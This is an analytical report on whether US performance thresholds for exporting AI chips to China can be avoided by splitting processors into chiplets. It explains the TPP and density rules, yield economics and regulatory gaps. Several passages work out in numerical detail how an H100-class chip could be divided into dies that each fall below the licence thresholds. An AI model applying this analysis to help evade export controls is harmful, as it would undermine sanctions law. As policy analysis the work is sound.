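# Whether chip-level export controls survive the move to chiplets

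## What do the chip thresholds measure, and what are chiplets?

Export controls on AI chips require a seller to get government permission before sending certain processors abroad. The United States has applied them since October 2022, mainly to limit China's supply of the processors used to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, defines the restricted chips mostly by performance. A processor needs a licence for China and several dozen other countries if its computing speed, or its speed relative to its size, exceeds a set threshold, though processors below the thresholds usually don't need one.

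These limits are finished-chip thresholds, meaning they apply to the assembled product. That was a natural choice in 2022, because Nvidia's leading processors each did their computing on one large piece of silicon. Newer ones combine several pieces, called chiplets, that a factory makes separately and joins at a late stage. Someone might therefore export parts that each fall below a limit and have them assembled into a restricted chip abroad. Whether this is legally and practically possible depends on what the limits measure and what the rules treat as one chip.

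### From design to server

An AI accelerator is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the work of training and running a neural network. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design accelerators but don't own chip factories. Their engineers use specialised software, most of it American, to lay out tens of billions of transistors, then send the design to a foundry as a file of geometric shapes.

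The foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan does this for Nvidia, AMD and Google; China's largest foundry is SMIC. The foundry prints the shapes, layer upon layer, onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. One wafer has room for about sixty copies of a circuit the size of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator released in 2022. Machines test the copies and saw the wafer apart, and each piece is called a die.

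A bare die cannot work until the package supplies it with power, memory and a way to exchange data. For an accelerator, the packaging company places the logic dies, which do the computing, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin base of very fine wiring, then mounts this assembly on a larger carrier with electrical contacts underneath. TSMC does much of this work itself. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, do much of the rest. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Contract manufacturers then solder the package onto a circuit board, and server makers put several accelerators, often eight, into one machine.

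So the product changes hands several times, and often moves between countries, before a data centre receives it. The performance limits take effect near the end of this process.

### Why one processor now takes several dies

For years, chipmakers usually made accelerators faster by making the die bigger. Die size is limited because the machine that prints the circuit exposes one rectangle of the wafer at a time, and the largest rectangle it can expose is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds the limit by placing two dies of nearly the maximum size side by side. A link of 10 terabytes per second connects them, which is fast enough for software to treat the pair as a single processor. The newest printing machines draw finer lines but expose only half as large a rectangle, so chipmakers will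 have more reason to split designs across several dies.

Splitting a processor into smaller dies also lowers its cost. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, and in a simple model the share of faultless dies is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative rate of one defect per ten square centimetres, 45% of dies measuring eight square centimetres are faultless, compared with 67% of dies half that size. A maker who tests the small dies first and pairs only good ones uses about 12 square centimetres of wafer per processor, compared with nearly 18 for the single large die. The real saving is smaller because makers also rescue flawed dies by switching off the faulty parts. For example, Nvidia sells the main version of the H100 with 132 of its 144 computing units switched on.

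Chiplets also let designers mix manufacturing processes in one package. Arithmetic circuits shrink well with each new generation of factory technology, but memory cells and the circuits that drive signals off the chip now barely shrink, so printing them on the most expensive wafers wastes money. In AMD's MI325X, eight dies from TSMC's 5-nanometre process do the computing. They sit on four larger dies from an older 6-nanometre process, which hold extra memory and handle communication with the outside. The package also contains eight stacks of HBM.

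A die that works together with others in this way is a chiplet, and splitting what would be one large die into several is called disaggregation. Moving data between dies takes more energy than moving it within one, the link takes up some of each die's edge, and an assembly fault can ruin a package of good parts. Designers accept these drawbacks for commercial reasons and would do so even without export controls, so a regulator cannot treat a multi-die design as a sign of evasion.

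### Total processing performance and performance density

US law gives each kind of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI accelerators come under ECCN 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out in full. Two quantities do most of the work. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

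TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the largest among the inputs to the multiplication. The total covers every processing unit on the chip, and if a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

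Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its advertisements also give a figure twice as high, for tables of numbers with many zeros that the chip can skip, but the rule uses only the "dense" figure. The 1,979 already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so the TPP is the same. Because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, a designer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different bit length.

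The second quantity relates speed to silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

For the H100, that is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19. ECCN 3A090 uses the two quantities in four tests, and a data-centre chip that meets any one of them is controlled.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
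| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph .a covers the chips that concern BIS most. Paragraph .b covers a weaker tier of chips. Exporters can ship these under a lighter procedure, which for China has meant applying to BIS at least 25 days beforehand. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls under neither paragraph, whatever its performance density.

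Nvidia's published specifications for some of its older data-centre products show how the tests sort real chips:

| Chip | Year | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | outside both |
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| A30 | 2021 | 2,640 | 826 | 3.2 | 3A090.b |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 2023 | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |

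The A100 exceeds both of the main limits by a few per cent. The A30 uses the same die with much of it switched off, so it is slower. Because the die area is unchanged, the A30's performance density is lower too.

When a package holds several dies, the rule counts the whole area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface instead of lying flat in it. Foundries generally use them from the 16-nanometre generation onwards. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that analysed the October 2023 rules, the Commerce Department clarified at a briefing that November that on-die memory caches count towards the area but separate memory stacks such as HBM do not. The MI325X's four 6-nanometre dies therefore count, along with its eight computing dies. Because this supporting silicon adds to the area, a package with a lot of it has a lower density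 than its computing dies would have alone.

The last element is the data-centre test, which exempts from the limits in both paragraphs any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker has not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". At 4,800 and above, a chip for other uses qualifies for the lighter procedure. CSET gives the example of a shipment to China of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card. According to CSET, whether a chip counts as a data-centre product depends on features such as a high-bandwidth connector and on how press releases and datasheets present it. Those are reasonable signs for a boxed graphics card, but a loose die has no box and often no public datasheet. This is one reason BIS has a separate foundry presumption, which treats advanced logic chips leaving a foundry or an OSAT as controlled until someone shows otherwise.

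### From bandwidth to density

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more on a speed measure almost identical to TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It had no density test. The data exchange rate matters because developers train a large model on thousands of accelerators at once. These must constantly swap intermediate results, and slow links leave fast chips idle.

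To comply with the rule, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same arithmetic speed but with links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS, as quoted by CSET, concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the bandwidth condition, so the A800 and H800 became restricted because of their speed alone.

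CSET infers that officials also worried about Chinese companies buying weaker chips in larger numbers, each chip under 4,800, and therefore wanted to lower the performance limit to 1,600. A limit of 1,600 alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards, which the government did not want to control. Density could distinguish these from the chips it did want to control, because newer designs and manufacturing processes get more computing out of each square millimetre, and usually out of each watt.

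On paper, as the table above shows, it takes about eight V100s or about eight L4s to match the arithmetic of one H100. But by Nvidia's ratings, eight V100s draw around 2,400 watts and eight L4s draw under 600, compared with 700 for the H100. A TPP limit of 1,600 alone would treat the V100 and the L4 alike, whereas the density test exempts the older, power-hungry V100 and restricts the newer, more efficient L4. Density is still only a proxy. The L4 has slow memory and no fast links to neighbouring chips, so eight of them would train a large model much worse than one H100, and neither TPP nor density measures that difference.

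BIS also gave simpler calculations as a reason for replacing the four original sub-paragraphs with the present .a and .b (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). One of the 43 responses to the 2022 version had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, though BIS disagreed.

### What counts as one chip

TPP is a total over "the integrated circuit", so it depends on what counts as one integrated circuit. CSET explains that the definition in US export law is broad enough to include several packages on a common circuit board, and that an exporter should therefore calculate TPP and density at the highest level of assembly, up to and including the board. A company cannot avoid the controls by putting several weak chiplets into one package, or several weak packages on one board, if the total exceeds the threshold. CSET adds that the controls have worked this way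 since the first rule of October 2022, so BIS had considered multi-die products from the beginning.

Performance is added up within a board but not across boards. Servers and other computers come under related ECCNs because they contain a chip that meets the limits in 3A090. If every board in a server stays below those limits, their combined performance does not make the server a controlled item.

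Dies that have not yet been packaged together do not have their TPPs added. CSET notes that a chip's TPP can rise or fall between the foundry and the packaging plant. In a single-die package, the bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished product, because the maker switches parts of it off during testing and packaging. An H100 die with all 144 units running at the usual speed would have a TPP of about 17,300, compared with 15,800 for the product. When a package contains several dies, each has a lower TPP than the whole. Chiplets therefore create a gap in the controls, because separate dies can fall below a threshold that the assembled package exceeds. The size of that gap depends on the TPPs of actual dies.

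### Where the law stands now

Most advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan, outside ordinary US jurisdiction. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology, including chips from foundries that use American equipment. The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence, often regardless of the item's performance. The two can work together. For some listed companies, a foundry needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it may send them any chips, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A rule that would extend the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies is on hold until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

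Chips that require a licence can still be exported if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the application. The important change for China in 2026 was in how BIS reviews these applications, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X could go to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review for China and Macau.

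The two ceilings fit the named products closely. By AMD's figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 pairs the H100's processor with faster memory, so its TPP is the same 15,800. Adding memory bandwidth makes sense, because a processor can't compute while it waits for data, but it too is a property of the assembled chip. The applicant must also report the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", which the rule defines to exclude links to other chips in the same package. The reported figure therefore omits all traffic among the MI325X's twelve logic dies and treats the package as one object.

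The new policy has several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports to China must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need. The total TPP a company ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers of the same product. Military users may not use the chips, even remotely over the internet. Every shipment must pass through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests the performance of a sample. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. The laboratory check is about as thorough as a test of finished chips can be, but it covers only sellers who submit a finished chip.

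Very little trade followed at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records from a House committee that show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China was itself restricting imports. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips the US had approved for each company had to stay outside mainland China.

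Sales then picked up and stopped again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason.

The latest change to the law, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It requires licences for exports to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, adds five countries to the licensing area and tightens the foundry presumption. None of the main changes in its summary alters the TPP and density limits. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues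 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule also keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, on which any American claim over a die from a Taiwanese foundry depends.

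## Does splitting a chip into several dies take it outside the thresholds?

John Lorenz, an analyst at the consultancy Yole, told the journalist Junko Yoshida that chiplets were potentially "a way to overcome some of these export controls". Many people have the same worry, but the argument behind it takes several steps, and some are weaker than others. It runs as follows:

1. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its TPP and performance density when it crosses the border.
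2. A designer can divide a restricted processor into dies that each fall below the limits.
3. US law tests each of those dies by itself.
4. No other control keeps the dies out of the restricted destination.
5. A company there can join the dies into a processor about as good as the original.

If all five premises are true, the thresholds restrain only companies that choose to ship finished chips. Premise 5 is mainly an engineering question, because a divided processor loses some performance and the company joining the dies needs advanced packaging and memory. The other four are questions of arithmetic and of how the rules are worded, and whether they hold depends first on where the dies are joined.

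### Where the dies are joined

If a company joins the dies before shipping the package to China, Premise 3 is false, because the Bureau of Industry and Security adds up the TPPs of all the dies in a package. The country of assembly makes no difference, provided it is outside the restricted destination. If a foundry in Taiwan sends bare dies to a packaging company in Malaysia, and the finished chip then goes to China, the shipment from Malaysia to China is a reexport. The Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) quotes the legal definition, which covers shipments of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another. Whoever makes that shipment must check the whole package against the thresholds.

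The argument that splitting a chip takes it outside the thresholds depends on the case where bare dies are exported to China and a Chinese company joins them. ECCN 3A090 does not require the exporter to add up the TPPs of parts that a customer will join later, so dies that are each below the limits do not need a licence on performance grounds.

Even here, US law may apply again after assembly. The licence requirement for 3A090 chips covers transfers within a restricted country as well as shipments to it. The assembled package exceeds the limits, and if the packaging plant used American equipment, the package may fall under the foreign direct product rule. If so, the Chinese packager would need an American licence to deliver it to a data centre elsewhere in China. The packager has little reason to apply for one, and BIS has few ways of finding out about the sale.

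In the remaining case, a Chinese foundry makes the dies and a Chinese company joins them. No chip is exported, so the thresholds don't apply. Lorenz estimated that if SMIC made a die with the H100's 80 billion transistors, it would measure about 3,000 square millimetres. No machine can print a die that size in one exposure, but the design could be split into four printable dies of 750 square millimetres each. His estimate implies about 27 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with roughly 100 million for the H100. SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process fits far more than 27 million, so a design for it would need less silicon. Chiplets help China in this case by weakening the separate controls on chipmaking equipment.

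### An H100 in ten parts

Premise 2 is easy to check for an idealised chip. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and none of the four tests applies below a TPP of 1,600. The first figure is 9.9 times the second, so the chip would have to be split into ten equal parts for each to fall below 1,600.

| Equal parts | TPP of each | Area of each (mm²) | Density | Each part, if for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
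| 1 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| 4 | 3,958 | 204 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| 9 | 1,759 | 90 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| 10 | 1,583 | 81 | 19.4 | outside both paragraphs |

Splitting a chip into smaller dies lowers the TPP of each die but not its density, which is a ratio. Density counts only once the TPP reaches 1,600. A tenth of an H100 falls below that, so its density doesn't count, even though it is more than three times the 5.92 limit and the silicon is as advanced as the H100's.

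The density test still makes splitting harder. Four parts would have been enough to get under the 4,800 limit if that were the only one, but the lower floor raised the number to ten. BIS could introduce that floor only because the density test exempted older chips.

The density limits are also hard to avoid above the floor. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 escapes both paragraphs only if its density is below 3.2. At the H100's density, it would take up about 118 square millimetres, so the maker would have to spread it over more than 718. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) explains that planar chiplets don't count towards the area. The extra 600 square millimetres would therefore have to be modern silicon rather than cheap filler.

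BIS could lower the floor further, but a floor of 800 would only raise the number of parts needed to twenty. It would also reach consumer products such as the RTX 4060, a mass-market gaming card that, by Nvidia's ratings, has a TPP of about 970 and a density of about 6.1. Only the data-centre test would then exempt the card, and that test works poorly for loose dies. With any floor high enough to spare ordinary electronics, a chip could still be split into enough parts that each falls below it.

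The computing dies in today's leading AMD and Nvidia accelerators are powerful enough to need licences individually. Each of the eight in AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 2,600. To escape both paragraphs with that TPP, a die would need a performance density under 1.6 and therefore an area above 1,600 square millimetres, nearly twice what a lithography machine can print at once. Each die in Nvidia's two-die Blackwell processors is more powerful still. Anyone who wanted to use the gap would have to design much smaller dies.

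The H100 is also no longer the obvious chip to imitate, because the Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews exports of H100-class chips to China case by case. Imitating a chip above that policy's TPP ceiling of 21,000 would be more useful. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 by the company's figures, and imitating it would take 23 parts.

The calculation treats a processor as uniform, which no processor is. The H100's 132 active computing units don't divide evenly by ten, but ten dies with 13 units each would provide 130, only two fewer than the H100, and each die would have a TPP of about 1,560. The bigger difficulty is that designers would have to divide or duplicate the rest of the die, including the shared cache, the memory controllers and the links to other chips, and give every small die extra circuits to communicate with its neighbours. If that made each die 20% larger,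 its density would fall only to about 16. The assembled package would keep nearly all of the H100's TPP, because TPP is a theoretical peak, but it would train models more slowly if its dies had to wait for data.

The better yield of small dies partly offsets this. At one defect per ten square centimetres, about 92% of the tenth-size dies would have no defects, compared with 44% of full-size ones.

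### How the control list classifies dies and wafers

Premise 3 depends on what counts as an integrated circuit. Entry 3A001 in the electronics category (Category 3) of the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of controlled goods, lists the types of integrated circuit. A monolithic integrated circuit is formed on a single piece of semiconductor. A multichip integrated circuit consists of two or more monolithic ones bonded to a common base. The much newer entry 3A090 has its own performance limits but refers to 3A001.a for examples of integrated circuits, so the same types appear to apply.

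A bare die is therefore an integrated circuit before anyone packages it, and an H100 die needs a licence for China even if it ships loose. By the same logic, a tenth of an H100 is also an integrated circuit. Ten of them in a tray are ten circuits, because nobody has yet bonded them to a common base. The definitions thus support premise 3, although 3A090 does not directly address a set of dies that a customer intends to join.

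The treatment of wafers is less clear. Mondaq's *Navigating the Export Controls on Semiconductors*, a guide for exporters, points out that the opening notes to 3A001 include one on wafers "for which the function has been determined", roughly those on which the factory has done enough work to fix what the circuit will do. Under that note, exporters must judge these wafers, finished or unfinished, by the parameters of 3A001.a, which cover matters such as radiation resistance and operating temperature. ECCN 3A090 has no wafer note of its own, and its reference to 3A001.a mentions only the examples of integrated circuits.

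Whether a wafer counts as one circuit or many hardly matters for a finished wafer of H100s, since each of its sixty or so dies exceeds the limits. A wafer of dies a tenth that size is harder to classify. It would hold nearly 800 dies, each below the floor, but its TPP would be about 1.26 million if the whole wafer counted as one circuit. Each die probably counts separately, because the definition of a monolithic circuit requires elements that are indivisibly associated, and the maker intends to cut these dies apart. Cerebras, an American company, sells a processor that occupies most of a wafer and is never cut up, so that whole piece is plainly one circuit. An unfinished wafer adds another problem, because the maker may not yet have decided how many of each die's computing units to switch on.

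A loose die's speed is uncertain too. Under the rule, a chip's theoretical peak is assumed to be the highest figure its manufacturer advertises. Many loose dies have no advertised figure, and the actual peak depends on the clock rate, which the company that packages and cools the die can change. A tenth of an H100 is about 1% below the floor, so a clock slightly faster than the seller declared would put it over the floor. A cautious designer would therefore divide the chip into eleven or twelve parts instead of ten.

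ECCN 3E001 separately covers the technology for producing chips that come under 3A090. A drawing of the assembled package describes a restricted chip even if no single die in it is restricted. An American company that sent a Chinese packager instructions for joining the dies would therefore probably need a licence for the instructions, though not for the dies.

A Chinese designer would already have the drawings, but it would need a foreign foundry to make advanced dies. According to CSET, a company headquartered in China needs a licence to send the design file for a controlled chip to a foundry abroad if it used American design software. It is unclear from the text whether this rule covers a file for one-tenth of a controlled chip.

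Dies below the 3A090 limits stay on the control list, usually in a lower tier, 3A991.p, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2022. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it covered otherwise unlisted integrated circuits with a processing performance of 8 trillion operations per second or more. A tenth of an H100 performs about 198 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 25 times that level. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made a conforming change to the paragraph and allowed chips in it, many of them ordinary, to use a licence exception for consumer communication devices. Exporting 3A991.p chips to a few heavily sanctioned countries requires a licence. Exporting them to China normally requires one only if the buyer or the intended use triggers a different rule.

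### Controls that apply below the limits

Premise 4 is not always true, because several US controls depend on who will receive a chip or what they will do with it. The most direct is the Entity List, to which BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, in October 2023. Foundries need a licence to send these developers any die, however slow, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the requirement also covers anyone acting on the developers' behalf.

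Some end-use rules also cover weaker chips. Exporters need a licence for chips in 3A991 if they know the chips will go into a supercomputer in China. The 2022 rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit figure by Nvidia's ratings, so a company assembling dies for a large data centre could trigger the rule. But AI training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits, so a designer who left out most of the 64-bit and 32-bit circuits could build a much larger AI system without meeting the definition.

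BIS can also notify an individual company that a product needs a licence. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government had imposed such a requirement on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and, assuming the H100's die area, a density of 2.9, so it was outside both paragraphs of 3A090. The requirement also covered other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS could presumably do the same for a sub-threshold die meant to be joined to others in China, if it knew about the die and the die was subject to US rules.

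That condition about US rules is a serious weakness. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chipmakers, noted that the October 2022 rule applied foreign direct product rules only to high-performance chips, Entity List companies and supercomputing. A weak die from a Taiwanese foundry may belong to none of these groups. In that case, the United States has no jurisdiction over its shipment to China unless the die contains enough American content or another provision covers it. For such a die, the thresholds determine both whether it needs a licence and whether American export law applies to it at all.

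Some of the newer controls use the same thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that its guidance on companies headquartered in China concerns 3A090 chips and related products. The November 2026 rule on remote access has a limit that Morrison Foerster put at 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, counted across a whole data centre and any linked ones. But it also covers only items in 3A090 and related entries, so a weak die is outside this rule as well.

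It was unclear from the start how the controls applied to packaging plants. The association welcomed BIS guidance that the 2022 restrictions on supplying Chinese chip factories did not cover assembly, testing and packaging, as long as they did not "alter the technology levels". Joining ten dies does not change the transistors, but it turns ten unrestricted chips into a restricted one. The guidance was written with factory technology in mind and fits this case badly.

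The association also asked BIS about products that combine parts from several sources. It wanted to know whether the Entity List rule would cover a component made by an unlisted company if a listed company supplied all the other components and a third company, also unlisted, assembled and sold the product. The rule applied when a listed company was a "party" to the transaction and gave examples such as a purchaser or end user, but its wording did not make clear whether it covered this arrangement. A chiplet product could easily have suppliers like these.

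All these controls require someone to know or suspect where the die is going. CSET notes that companies are liable if they know a violation is likely, and that one employee's knowledge counts as the company's. That gives a foundry good reason to ask questions, but it offers less protection against a buyer who sets up a new company and lies about the product, which is easier while the rule on affiliates of listed companies is suspended.

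### Redesign, smuggling and detection

Defenders of the 2023 limits can argue that the limits worked as intended, because they ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800 to China. On this view, if buyers then turned to smuggled chips, the problem was with enforcement rather than with the definition.

People who could legally buy small dies and turn them into an equally good processor would have little reason to risk smuggling or similar evasion, yet there is plenty of evidence of both. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in January 2025 that it had seen "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In November 2026 it added five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to the licensing area because of the risk of diversion. The same month, House Democrats asked for records of a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes'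 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Redesign continued alongside smuggling. After the 2023 limits took effect, Nvidia created the H20, which stayed just below them by keeping its speed under 2,400 on a large die. It was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, so redesign was still possible but now sacrificed more performance. Smuggling is also weak evidence about what chiplets will make possible later. Smugglers can divert a finished Nvidia server in weeks, and it comes with software that developers already use, while a new processor made of ten or more dies takes years to design. The absence of a known chiplet workaround so far is better evidence that the route is slow and expensive than that the law blocks it.

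The remedy depends on whether the definition has a gap or a violation has gone undetected. If a customer tells a foundry that a die has a TPP of 1,500 when it really has 5,000, the existing definition covers the die, but the foundry has failed to notice. BIS concluded that this could easily happen. Contracts may prevent a foundry from examining a customer's design file, and even when they don't, the file may not reveal the chip's performance. The warning sign that BIS introduced in 2023 applied to products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A die one-tenth the size of an H100 would have about 8 billion transistors.

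If the customer instead declares the TPP truthfully as 1,583, has no listed partners and sends the dies to Shanghai for joining, inspecting the dies would reveal nothing unlawful under 3A090, and a better test would only confirm the declared figure. Stopping this shipment would require rules that consider the package the dies are going into, or another control that applies to the buyer or the use.

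BIS's own example, which combines the two problems, is a customer who orders a chip with slightly fewer transistors than the warning level and hires a separate company to package it into a product that exceeds the thresholds. If the chip is packaged in Taiwan and the product then goes to China without a licence, someone has broken an existing rule without the foundry seeing it. If the chip is packaged in China, exporting the die may have been lawful. BIS presented both cases as problems of detection.

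*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes a broader version of the criticism. It argues that the controls assume someone can verify how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries and prevent restricted buyers from "aggregating lower-performance chips", but provide no way to do any of these. The criticism is fair on verification and diversion. On aggregation, it is right about separate dies that nobody has yet joined, but too broad for dies that a company joins before export.

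BIS's main fix, the foundry presumption, requires foundries and OSATs to consider the final package when they ship advanced dies. It does not apply to anyone else, so a trader who already holds such dies outside China still checks each die separately against the thresholds.

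## How much computing power can be built from parts below the thresholds?

Even if small dies can lawfully reach China individually, someone there still has to combine them into a useful processor. No company has announced an H100 equivalent built from ten dies, so the evidence on how well that would work comes from cost models, design studies and multi-die processors whose dies are mostly far above the limits.

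### Small dies help weak factories most

The simple yield model estimates the share of working dies as e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the defect rate, so a higher defect rate reduces the yield of a large die much more than that of a small one. Kim (2026), in *Chiplets and Advanced Packaging*, compares one die of 800 square millimetres with four of 200. The table makes this comparison for a good process, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and a poor one, with 0.5.

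| Defects per cm² | Faultless 800 mm² dies | Faultless 200 mm² dies | Wafer area per processor, one large die | Wafer area per processor, four small dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 82% | 17.8 cm² | 9.8 cm² |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 37% | 437 cm² | 21.7 cm² |

Splitting the die saves the good factory a little under half the silicon per processor. In the poor factory, a wafer with room for sixty large dies would produce about one that works, but the same wafer cut into quarter-size dies would produce enough working dies for more than twenty processors. The poor factory with small dies uses only slightly more silicon per processor than the good factory with large ones.

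The formula exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die ruin only that die. Tang and Xie (2022), in *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies*, use a version that allows for clustering when they model the layer that connects the dies. Their version is (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α set at 3 for illustration, 8% of the poor factory's large dies work, and 42% of its small ones do. The small dies then need about a fifth of the silicon that the large ones need, instead of a twentieth. Switching off faulty computing units, as Nvidia does, also makes many defective large dies usable.

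Tang and Xie also compared the cost of whole products. They put the computing circuits on 7-nanometre dies and the input and output circuits on a cheaper 12-nanometre die. For their smallest system, with 5 billion transistors of computing logic, two computing dies were best and improved cost efficiency by 34% over a single 7-nanometre die. With 50 billion transistors, eight were best, and the improvement was 77%. Those gains assume a cheap organic base, whose contacts are too coarse for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An accelerator with HBM needs a finer connecting layer. In their model, connection and bonding then add up to half the cost of the computing dies if that layer is organic, and much more if it is silicon.

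### What it costs to join them again

A fault in assembly can spoil every die already in the package. In Tang and Xie's model, assembly losses therefore multiply, so the chance of successfully assembling ten dies is the bonding yield to the ninth power. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 91% of ten-die packages survive. If each succeeds 95% of the time, only 63% survive, and attaching five memory stacks at the same rate brings the figure below half. A country that is behind in packaging could lose much of the yield it gained on the wafer during assembly.

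Links between dies also use power. *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024), a conference presentation on AMD's packaging methods, puts the energy at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each bit that crosses between dies in a package. At that rate, Blackwell's link of 10 terabytes per second draws about 20 watts. Ten dies, each a tenth the size of the H100's, would have 13 borders between neighbours if arranged in two rows of five. If each border carried 3 terabytes per second, about what Blackwell's link carries across the same length of edge, the links would draw about 80 watts in total. The H100 draws 700 watts, so the extra power would be significant, but a buyer could accept it.

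Delay is a smaller problem when there are only a few dies. The South Korean company Rebellions reports a delay of 11 nanoseconds between the four dies of its Rebel 100 accelerator, whereas fetching data from HBM typically takes hundreds of nanoseconds. The Rebel 100 performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, almost exactly that of an H100. It draws up to 600 watts. Four dies can therefore match the H100's TPP and, according to the company, software can treat them as one die. But each die has a TPP of about 4,000, well above the floor of 1,600.

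Splitting the work among more, smaller dies makes data travel further. *Hecaton* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements on Simba, an experimental chip on which communication accounted for more than half the overhead once 36 dies shared the work. Simba is an imperfect guide because its dies were tiny, and the whole package performed at most 128 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of an H100's rate. But its communication problem is general. A silicon layer under the whole package lets distant dies communicate directly, but its cost rises as the package grows. Small silicon bridges are cheaper but connect only neighbours, so data for a distant die must pass through the dies in between.

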